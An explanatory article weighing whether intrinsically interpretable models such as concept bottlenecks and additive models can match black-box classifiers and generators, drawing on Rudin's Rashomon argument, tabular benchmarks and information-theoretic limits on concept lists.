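# Whether intrinsically interpretable architectures can match black-box generative models in output quality

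## What it means to route a model through named concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, by computing long lists of numbers in a series of layers. In most networks, the numbers in between don't correspond to anything a person could name, and such networks are usually called black boxes. Some researchers instead make part of the computation pass through quantities with a plain meaning, such as "black wings" for a bird, "smiling" for a face or "contract law" for a paragraph of text, which a person can read and change. Researchers disagree about whether these models can produce output as good as a black box's. Much of the disagreement depends on how strictly the computation has to pass through these concepts and which black box the models are compared with.

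### Intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability

A post-hoc explanation describes a model after training, using a separate tool. An intrinsically interpretable model has readable parts inside its computation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the readable parts lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing them changes the output.

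A model can display correct concepts without using them to produce its output. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that predicts both a label and a set of concepts from the same input. If a user changes "black wings" to "white wings", the predicted species stays the same because the network doesn't use the predicted concepts to choose the label. A linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a finished network's internal numbers, has the same weakness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

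Rudin (2018) argues more generally against separate explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it could replace it, so if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so an explanation that the model flags people because they are black could be fairly accurate even though the model never uses race.

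A model is intrinsically interpretable if its output has to pass through the readable part, even if that part was trained later. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) freeze a trained image generator and train a small concept layer between its two halves. Every image then passes through that layer, so the combined model is intrinsically interpretable despite the "post-hoc" in the title. They also offer a "concept controller" that takes less compute. It detects concepts in the generator's internal state and helps a user steer the image, but it stays outside the generator, and they do not count it as inherently interpretable.

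Passing the test is a fairly modest achievement. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) objects that designers often constrain one part of an "intrinsic" model and leave the rest as ordinary black-box components. For example, a user of a bird classifier may see that it detected black wings but not how it got from pixels to wings.

### The concept bottleneck

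The best-known design is the concept bottleneck, a layer whose units stand for named concepts and through which the rest of the model receives its information. Koh and colleagues write it as x → c → y. A network g maps the input x to concept values c, and a function f maps c to the output y, so the prediction is f(g(x)). To build one, they take an ordinary network, resize one layer to one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept.

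Their bird classifier has 112 yes-or-no attributes and 200 species. A toy version with four attributes and invented numbers shows the mechanism. In this version, f is linear, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the attribute values, and g has already processed a photograph.

| Attribute | Value from g | Weight for cormorant | Weight for crow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | +1 | +2 |
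| Red breast | 0.0 | −2 | −2 |
| Hooked beak | 0.3 | +1 | −1 |
| Webbed feet | 0.9 | +3 | −3 |

The cormorant scores 0.9 + 0.3 + 2.7 = 3.9 and the crow scores 1.8 − 0.3 − 2.7 = −1.2, so the answer is cormorant. A birdwatcher who can see that the feet are not webbed sets the webbed-feet value to 0. The cormorant's score becomes 1.2 and the crow's becomes 1.5, so the answer changes to crow. Researchers call such an edit an intervention.

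Training needs photographs with labels for both the attributes and the species, and it uses two losses, that is, two measures of error that the training procedure tries to reduce. The concept loss compares each predicted attribute with the true one, and the task loss compares the predicted species with the true species. Koh and colleagues combine them in three ways:

- **Independent training** fits g to the true attributes and, separately, fits f to predict species from the true attributes. In use, f receives g's imperfect guesses instead.
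- **Sequential training** fits g first and then fits f to g's guesses, so f can adapt to the mistakes g tends to make.
- **Joint training** fits both at once, minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a number the designer chooses.

The choice of training method matters for any later claim about lost performance. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) states that independent training gives the closest match between units and their human meaning but tends to perform worse, because f never saw noisy attributes in training. Joint training lets the concepts shift towards whatever helps the task. With λ near zero it amounts to training a black box with a narrow layer, and as λ grows without limit it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues saw the concepts shift in a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays.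 When they set λ to 0.01, replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse, because the units no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

### From classifiers to generators

A classifier that has to choose one of 200 bird species discards almost everything in its input, and a good list of attributes may contain all it needs. A generator has to produce the whole photograph, including the feathers and the blurred branch behind the bird. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024), which brought the concept bottleneck to generators, calls it unrealistic to expect a complete list of concepts in this setting. Its example is a human face, which might have labels for hair colour, eye colour and skin tone but hardly for everything in the picture. One of the paper's datasets has faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels,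 or about 3.1 million colour values each, with labels for eight concepts. If the part that draws the picture received only eight yes-or-no answers, it could draw at most 256 different faces.

The main families of generator build their output in different ways, and the concept layer goes in a different place in each.

A **variational autoencoder (VAE)** has an encoder, which compresses an example into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the example from that list. To generate a new example, it draws the list at random and runs the decoder on it. Ismail and colleagues make the concept layer the first layer of the decoder.

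A **generative adversarial network (GAN)** consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Here the output of the concept layer becomes the generator's input.

A **diffusion model** learns to remove noise from corrupted examples, then generates by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) reports that this takes tens to hundreds of passes through the network per image, compared with one for a VAE or a GAN, but that diffusion models soon overtook GANs in quality. The concept layer sits in the middle of the denoising network.

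A language model produces text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they compute a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, pick one and repeat (Tewari, 2025, *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*). Masked diffusion language models, a newer kind, learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, is a masked diffusion model. Its concept module is between the main network and the final layer, which scores the possible tokens.

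### Measuring output quality

For a classifier the usual measure is accuracy, the share of examples it gets right. Generated images have no single right answer, so researchers compare a whole set of them with a set of real ones. The standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. It uses Inception-v3, an existing image-recognition network, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers. It then summarises each set by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which records how the 2,048 numbers vary together, and computes

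FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₂Σ₁)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average image differs between the sets and the second when the variation differs. Lower is better.

FID is a rough measure because two very different sets of images can share a mean and a covariance. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can exploit this to lower the score without visibly changing the images. It also notes that a stable estimate usually takes 50,000 samples. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) reports that FID can disagree with human judgments and behaves inconsistently across sample sizes. A small difference in FID between two models is therefore weak evidence about how their images look, and scores from different sample sizes should not be compared.

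For language models the basic measure is cross-entropy loss, the average surprise of the model at the true next token:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(true token i | the tokens before it).

The loss is in nats when it uses natural logarithms. A model that always gives the true token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. When the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of the true token's probability falls by about a tenth. The loss on real text has a floor above zero because language is partly unpredictable, and Tewari calls this floor the entropy rate. Masked diffusion models average their training loss over hidden tokens only, so it is not directly comparable with an autoregressive model's.

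Developers also report benchmark averages, the mean score over a collection of tests. These are closer to what users care about, but they depend on which tests are included, and small gains on some kinds of task can hide a large loss on another.

### Why the comparison needs a matched control

Unless the comparison is fair, these measures can't show how much output quality a model loses by being interpretable. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. A comparison can also unfairly favor interpretability, as when a new interpretable model beats an old black box that had less data.

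A matched control isolates how much the interpretability constraint reduces output quality. It is a black-box model with the same backbone, data and compute, but without the constraint. Koh and colleagues trained one by keeping the architecture and dropping the concept loss. They then trained another without the narrow layer, in case the narrowness itself hurt performance, and the two controls performed about equally. For a concept layer inserted into a frozen generator, the natural control is the same generator without the layer.

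Training a large language model twice, with and without a concept module, is expensive, so developers often compare their model with whatever others are available. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs do both. They train autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the module across a range of compute budgets, which comes close to a matched test. They also compare Steerling-8B's benchmark average with those of other open models of similar size, which had roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. A gap in that second comparison could come from the concepts, the compute, the training text or the diffusion objective, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

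### Three views, and two kinds of bottleneck

Researchers disagree about whether routing a model through named concepts must reduce its accuracy. Rudin calls the supposedly necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Others argue that some loss is unavoidable because a list of concepts rarely contains everything the task requires; *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) calls the resulting gap inevitable. A third view is that models that lose no accuracy are passing unnamed information around or through the concepts. This view draws on *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025), which observes that a unit that predicts a concept may also encode other information, known as leakage.

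People who hold these views are often talking about different architectures. In a strict bottleneck, all information from input to output passes through the named concepts. In the toy bird classifier, a crow and a raven have the same four attributes, so a strict model whose units encode only their named attributes cannot tell them apart. The obvious remedy is to add a fifth, unnamed unit and let training determine what it encodes. Most concept-based generators have an unnamed channel like this in some form. Ismail and colleagues add a block for "unknown concepts" and penalise it for overlapping with the known ones, while Kulkarni and colleagues place 40 unlabelled numbers beside their concepts. In Steerling-8B, part of each token's score comes from a residual, which is what remains of the model's internal state after subtracting the contributions of all concepts.

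Gao and colleagues class such hybrids as intrinsically interpretable because the named concepts lie on a path to the output, though it is no longer the only path. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side route prevents users from cleanly editing a single concept, because that route may carry information about the same thing. Debot and Marra propose running these models in two modes. The default mode uses both the concepts and the unnamed channel. The bottleneck mode replaces the unnamed channel's content with something that does not depend on the input, so that only the concepts can inform the answer. If the fifth unit of the bird classifier had learned to encode the species, the default mode could match a black box while ignoring all four attributes, and the bottleneck mode would be little better than guessing.

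## The view that interpretability need not cost quality

Rudin's claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests, because she makes her case mainly for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a plain meaning, such as age or number of past arrests. She writes that on such tables, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often predict no better than a short list of if-then rules or logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability.

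One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that draws on more than 130 factors and that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with only three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar rates of false alarms and misses. COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand, but Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods did about as well as interpretable ones at this task.

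She adds that readability can raise accuracy. When her team was predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

The opposing view, that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, goes back to a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the simple models he had in mind, linear models and trees from CART, were the wrong ones. CART, a 1984 algorithm, builds a tree by rules of thumb and never optimises it as a whole. Bruce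 Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, objected at the time that his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for a large class of problems.

### The Rashomon argument

Breiman observed that very different equations often fit the same data with about the same minimum error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. He took it as a warning against treating any single model as the truth about the data. Rudin turns it into an argument for interpretable models:

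1. For many datasets, a large number of different models come close to the lowest achievable error.
2. A large and varied set of good models probably contains one that a person can read.
3. A designer who insists on a readable model is then choosing among near-equals and gives up very little.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to some depth. Let L̂(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, and let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest average loss. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

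R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls inside this set,

V(R(F, θ)) / V(F),

where V counts the models if the class is finite and measures a volume if it is continuous. Suppose a class has 100,000 trees, the best of them misclassifies 28% of cases, and θ is 0.01. If 1,000 of the trees misclassify 29% or fewer, the ratio is 1%. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, work with a slightly different set, which measures the tolerance from a reference model fixed in advance. They use it to find out how far good models can differ in their reliance on a particular variable.

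Models that predict about equally well can differ greatly in how much they rely on a given variable. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an example using several kinds of model fitted to credit records from FICO. One was an additive model, and another was boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The two predicted about equally well, but when the researchers scrambled a column holding an outside estimate of risk, the loss rose by 18% for the boosted trees and by only 1% for the additive model.

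Semenova, Rudin and Parr use a packing argument to explain why a large Rashomon set should contain a readable model. They assume that every good complex model has a simple one within distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. They then fill the Rashomon set with non-overlapping balls of radius δ. Each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of balls that fit inside it. The argument requires simple models to be spread throughout the complex class, since a cluster in one part of the class could miss the Rashomon set entirely. It also requires a smooth loss, so that a small change in a model's outputs changes its error only slightly.

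The same paper gives an example with a class of 100,000 models and a Rashomon ratio of 1%. If 526 "simple" models are drawn at random from this class, there is at least a 99% chance that the best of them comes close to the best model overall. The random draw stands in for a simple class that happens to be spread evenly through a complex one. The guarantee also depends on errors over all possible data, which nobody can observe. As an indirect sign to use in practice, Semenova and colleagues suggest checking whether many different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, in which case its Rashomon set may well be large.

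### Why noisy data have many good models

Noise here means randomness in the outcome itself. Of two people with identical credit records, one may repay a loan and the other may not, and no model can predict which from the records. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how this kind of noise can lead to a high Rashomon ratio.

The first step is that noisy labels increase the variance of the loss. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases and someone flips a fifth of the labels at random. Its error rate becomes 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%. The variance of its loss on a single case is the error rate times one minus the error rate, so it rises from about 0.05 to about 0.18.

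Higher variance makes training error a worse guide to error on new data. For models in the Rashomon set, Semenova, Chen and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between the two that includes the term

√( (2σ² / n) · log(|R| / ε) ),

where σ² is the largest variance of the loss among those models, n is the number of training cases, |R| is the number of models in the set and ε is the accepted chance that the limit fails. An analyst who notices the gap, by testing on data held back from training, will switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.

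Good models make up a larger share of a simpler model class, because extra complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. Semenova, Chen and colleagues proved this for decision trees under assumptions they consider typical, and observed the same pattern for trees and linear models across 19 datasets. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose, on average, as more labels were flipped.

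They acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and the Rashomon set better than theory does. Their proofs mostly use a loss that counts mistakes, though one result covers ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a squared loss. It is unclear how to extend the work to some other losses, such as exponential loss, where a single badly misclassified case could determine which models count as good.

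### The evidence from tables

Most tests of the view use tables, where every input already has a name. Some of the best interpretable models for tables are generalized additive models, or GAMs. A GAM learns a separate curve for each column and adds up the results:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ).

A loan officer can plot the curve for one column and see exactly what that column contributes to any decision. An extended version of the model adds terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of columns, which a person can still plot. Gao and colleagues describe the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns both kinds of term by boosting.

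The FICO records come from a 2018 competition whose organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they did not expect an interpretable model to be competitive. The task is to predict default from 23 columns of credit history. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report these scores, among others. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

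| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.722 | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 0.697 | 0.757 |

The additive model's lead over the boosted trees and the neural network is smaller than the variation between test samples, so the result is best treated as a tie. A single decision tree with seven leaves, which an optimising algorithm found in about eight seconds, also reached roughly 72% accuracy.

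A more recent medical comparison had the same result. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an EBM with nine alternatives and treats differences of up to 0.005, a margin set in advance, as negligible. The EBM scored 0.8430, within that margin of both CatBoost, a boosted-tree program (0.8439), and TabICL (0.8440). TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a large network pretrained on many tables that can make predictions on a new one from its examples without further training. It took about 19 minutes of GPU time to score 88,413 survey respondents, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

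In other comparisons, the interpretable model did worse. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM reached 0.900. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a system for allocating donated kidneys settled 93.5% of cases with interpretable rules, but the average cost of its decisions was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys that only one of the system's two interpretable models could certify, so an average over many easy cases can hide a larger loss on the hard ones.

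A single dataset can't show how common each result is, so larger collections are more informative. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts an early survey by the statistician David Hand, which found that simple models often come close to complex ones without matching them, achieving more than 90% of their predictive power. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real-world tables. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best on tasks with a numerical answer, while no method consistently led on yes-or-no tasks. The study compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it can't measure the gap to a black box, but it shows that the choice of interpretable model matters.

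An EBM's settings also affect how well it compares with other models. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) compares an EBM with other models on 55 datasets but turns off the terms for pairs of columns to save computing time, and warns that this may understate what an EBM can do.

For *TabArena*, the broadest current benchmark, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. Their 16 initial models included the EBM, which they tuned over a range of settings supplied by its developers. They rank models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means a model should win ten times for each loss. In the first round, combinations of neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees, and foundation models did best on small datasets.

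Foundation models have since pulled far ahead. In the November 2026 standings given in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the leading model, LimiX-2-1016, has 1,998 points, while XGBoost with default settings has 1,000 by definition. That gap implies about 300 wins over XGBoost for each loss. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on the same 51 datasets, and the foundation model Kumo-Tabular wins 94.6% of its pairings.

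These standings are hard to reconcile with Rudin's remark that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. If every good method had already reached the limit set by noise, no model could win so consistently. An EBM that only matches boosted trees may now trail the best black box. However, Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that is slightly better everywhere gets a very high rating. In the cardiovascular comparison, for example, TabICL beat the EBM by only 0.001. The evidence from tabular data supports a modest version of the view that interpretability need not reduce quality. On noisy problems with meaningful columns, a good interpretable model is often within a percentage point or two of the best black box, and sometimes matches it.

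### Does the argument extend to generators?

The Rashomon argument concludes that a good interpretable model probably exists. Training still has to find it, and Rudin concedes that this may be hard. For rule lists and decision trees, she states the search as minimising

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model),

where λ is the amount of error a designer will accept to make the model one rule shorter. In general this problem is computationally very hard. CORELS solves it exactly for the Broward County data in under a minute by ruling out most of the possible rule lists without checking them. Newer algorithms can even list every good sparse tree for a dataset. The choice of algorithm makes a real difference, since CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set at all, according to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues. Such searches are practical because the models are small. An image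 or language generator may have billions of weights, and its training adjusts them step by step towards lower loss until it arrives at one model. A better or more readable model elsewhere in the class may never turn up.

Generators also lack named inputs. One pixel or one piece of a word means little by itself, and Rudin agrees that limiting the number of pixels a model uses makes no sense as a form of interpretability. Designers instead route the computation through a layer of concepts, so the packing argument must now assume that every good generator has a concept-based generator close to it. For trees, mathematicians have results on how well simple functions approximate complex ones. For concept layers, whether the assumption holds depends on the list of concepts, and it clearly fails for a face generator whose strict bottleneck has only eight yes-or-no concepts. Critics who think a narrow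 set of concepts must lose information start from this kind of failure.

The noise argument is even harder to apply to generative models. Rudin herself describes computer vision and language as non-noisy problems, because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. She notes that very complex networks dominate in these fields and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues add that if a complicated function determines the labels without noise, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. Low noise doesn't always have this effect. Nearly every method does well on MNIST, a clean dataset of handwritten digits, because the digits are easy to tell apart, but generating photorealistic images is much harder.

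Text generation is very noisy, since many different words can follow the same opening, but a generator has to reproduce this randomness, while a classifier can ignore it. Suppose one word follows a phrase 70% of the time and another word follows it otherwise. Three models give the more common word probabilities of 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99. All three pick the same word as most likely, so they score equally on a loss that counts mistakes, but their cross-entropy losses are 0.69, 0.61 and 1.39 nats. A small tolerance on cross-entropy would exclude at least the third model and perhaps the first, so fewer models perform almost equally well when the task is to match a whole distribution. The existing proofs about noise do not cover cross-entropy.

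The amount of data matters too. In the bound that Semenova, Chen and colleagues derive, the gap between error on training data and error on new data shrinks in proportion to the square root of n, the number of training examples. All else equal, a million times as much data makes that term a thousand times smaller. Steerling-8B trained on more than a trillion tokens. At that scale, overfitting gives a developer much less reason to choose a simpler class of models, and the argument from noise to simplicity depends on that choice. None of this proves that interpretable generators must be worse, but the best argument for expecting them to be equally good was developed for a different kind of problem.

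### The reply that models can learn their concepts

Defenders answer that a model does not need named inputs if it can learn meaningful parts during training. Rudin's example is a bird classifier with a prototype layer. The network picks out pieces of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and classifies a new bird by adding up how closely its parts resemble these pieces. Such networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, but Rudin reports that they have been about as accurate as the black-box models they are based on. They show that a model can learn useful concepts without a person listing them, but because they only classify images, they don't show that learned concepts can capture everything needed to generate one.

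*XNNTab* (2025) applies a similar idea to tables. It makes predictions from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal numbers as features, only a few of which are active at once. It beat other interpretable models on nearly all of its datasets. On two datasets it matched every standard black box in the comparison, including XGBoost, but on two others it trailed TabR, a stronger neural network.

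The reply also depends on when the designer imposes the constraint. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out that approximating an already chosen model usually does involve a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, because the model is a fixed, complicated, noise-free function that few simple models will match closely. Inserting a concept layer into a frozen generator poses much the same difficulty, because the second half of the generator was trained on the original internal values. A model trained with its concepts from the beginning can arrive at any good solution that uses them.

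Madsen and colleagues follow this approach for language. They had software attach hundreds of millions of free-form tags to millions of documents and then merge the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. They used these concepts to label over a trillion tokens of training text and built them into both the architecture and the loss. The resulting bottleneck is far wider than the face generator's, which has only eight concepts. Even so, they report a small, fixed offset in how performance scales with compute, which is a weaker claim than Rudin's tie on credit data. The Rashomon argument provides no way to predict the size of that offset, so the case for interpretable generators has to rest on comparisons with matched controls.

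## The view that a narrow set of concepts must lose information

The face generator with eight yes-or-no concepts is an extreme case, but researchers who think interpretability must reduce performance expect every short list of concepts to leave something out. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) warned that forcing a high-dimensional input through a few expert-defined concepts might lose information that the concepts don't capture. Gao and colleagues call the performance lost to such constraints an "alignment tax". Information theory gives the exact size of the loss for an ideal model.

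### What a missing concept costs

Let H be a network's hidden state, C the concept values that the network computes from H, and Y the correct output, such as the next token. Suppose a model sees only some quantity Z, which could be either H or C. For each value z, the correct outputs follow a distribution p(y|z), and the model answers with a distribution q of its own. Its average loss at that value is

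Σ p(y|z) log(1/p(y|z)) + KL(p‖q).

The sum is the entropy of p, the average surprise of a model that knows p exactly. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero when q equals p. The lowest loss any model can reach from Z, written L\*(Z), is therefore the entropy that remains in Y once Z is known, averaged over all values of Z. *On Experiments* (2025) derives this result for prediction problems in general, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) applies it to concept bottlenecks.

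Since the network computes C from H, anyone who knows H learns nothing more from C. The cost of replacing H with C is then

L\*(C) − L\*(H) = I(Y; H | C).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the amount of information H adds about the output once the concepts are known. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the concepts predict the output as well as the full hidden state does. This simple form is special to cross-entropy. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) proved that when the output has at least three possible values, conditional mutual information is the only measure of the benefit of extra information, up to a constant factor, that meets a basic consistency requirement. The requirement is that simplifying the prediction target, without discarding anything the extra information bears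 on, must not increase the measured benefit of that information.

Suppose, for example, that a story has a female doctor, and the next word is either "he" or "she". The concepts include the fact that a pronoun for the doctor comes next, but not the doctor's sex. The hidden state determines the word, so L\*(H) is zero at this token. If the two words are equally likely given the concepts, the best strict model gives each a probability of one half and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If 5% of tokens depend on a missing fact like this and the rest are unaffected, the average loss rises by 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.035 nats. This lowers the geometric mean of the true token's probability by about 3.4%.

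Other concepts may partly make up for the missing one. If they let the model put 90% probability on one of the words, and that word is correct 90% of the time, the added loss at those tokens falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. A single missing yes-or-no fact can add at most 0.69 nats of loss at a token, because it contains at most that much information.

For a classifier, the best strategy is to choose the most likely class given the concepts. Its error rate is therefore at least the average, over all concept values c, of

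1 − max p(y|c),

where the maximum is over the classes y. Suppose two bird species share every attribute on the list, and 60% of the birds with those attributes belong to the first species. The best strict model always guesses the first species and misclassifies 40% of these birds. If the two species make up one photograph in 50, the overall error rate rises by 0.8 percentage points.

Missing information can raise the cross-entropy loss without reducing accuracy. Suppose a missing fact determines whether the more likely of two words has a probability of 0.9 or 0.6, and the two cases are equally common. A model without the fact gives that word a probability of 0.75. It still picks the same word and is right 75% of the time, as it would be with the fact, but its loss rises from 0.50 to 0.56 nats. A concept list that doesn't reduce a classifier's accuracy may therefore still be too short for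 a language model.

The formula is exact, but it compares the best possible models, and trained networks fall short of both limits. The information in C also includes anything the units encode beyond their named concepts. For example, if a "webbed feet" unit outputs 0.93 for ducks and 0.91 for cormorants, that difference is leaked information about the species. The loss is therefore unavoidable only when the units encode nothing but their named concepts and those concepts leave out something relevant.

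### When a list of concepts is complete

A list of concepts is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to the output. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this condition as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the input X provides almost no further information about the output Y once the true concepts C are known. The bird dataset that Koh and colleagues prepared, with 112 attributes, satisfies it by construction because each species has its own attribute profile. Good results on this dataset are therefore weak evidence about tasks for which nobody has a complete list.

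To create an incomplete version, Espinosa Zarlenga sorted the attributes into 28 groups, such as size or wing colour, and kept seven groups at random, which left 22 attributes. A strict model with independent training then identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a hybrid with the same 22 attributes and 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%. The two models detected the attributes about equally well, so poor detection can't explain the gap of 26 percentage points. Most of the gap probably comes from the missing attributes, though some may come from independent training, which tends to lower accuracy anyway.

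Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how complete a list is. They developed it for explaining finished networks, but it is useful for bottlenecks too:

completeness = (A_C − A_R) / (A_F − A_R).

A_C is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone, A_F is the full network's accuracy, and A_R is the accuracy of random guessing. If a network classifies 200 bird species with 80% accuracy, the concepts alone allow 50%, and guessing gives 0.5%, the score is (50 − 0.5)/(80 − 0.5), or 0.62.

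The score depends on the assumption that each concept is a direction in the space of the network's internal values. To find A_C, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to turn concept scores back into internal values, which they feed into the unchanged upper part of the original network, so a low score could mean that the small network trained badly. A high score doesn't show that the concepts make sense to people. Yeh and colleagues note that if complete concepts look incoherent, the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

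They also give an example in which nearly all the concepts are useless without the last one. A network outputs 1 if an odd number of attributes are present, and each attribute is present or absent with equal probability. Someone who knows every attribute except one can only guess the output, so the completeness score is 0. Adding the last attribute raises it to 1. The loss likewise stays at 0.69 nats until the last attribute is added. Real attributes usually overlap, and each tends to help a little by itself, but the example shows that the share of concepts a designer has listed is a poor guide to the share of information those concepts carry.

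This score is based on accuracy. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) instead ask how closely a function of the concepts can reproduce the network's numerical outputs. They let any function replace the upper part of the network, which separates the information in the concepts from how well one particular decoder uses it.

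### When a smaller class of models helps

With limited training data, a model that sees less can still make better predictions. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse this without defining interpretability. They assume only that a designer starts with some class of models and then allows a subset of it. A trained model's error has two parts:

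error = approximation error + estimation error.

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error that comes from training on only a sample of the data, which may lead to a worse model. Restricting the class to a subset can never lower the approximation error, because every model in the subset was already available. It may lower the estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to overfit.

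Suppose the best black box is wrong on 5% of cases and the best interpretable model on 7%. With 1,000 training examples, estimation error adds 6 percentage points to the black box's error rate and 2 to the interpretable model's, so the interpretable model is more accurate, with 9% error compared with 11%. If estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, 100,000 examples reduce these additions to 0.6 and 0.2 points. The black box is then more accurate, with 5.6% error compared with 7.2%. More data shrinks the advantage of choosing from a smaller class of models, but it doesn't reduce the 2-point gap between the best models in each class.

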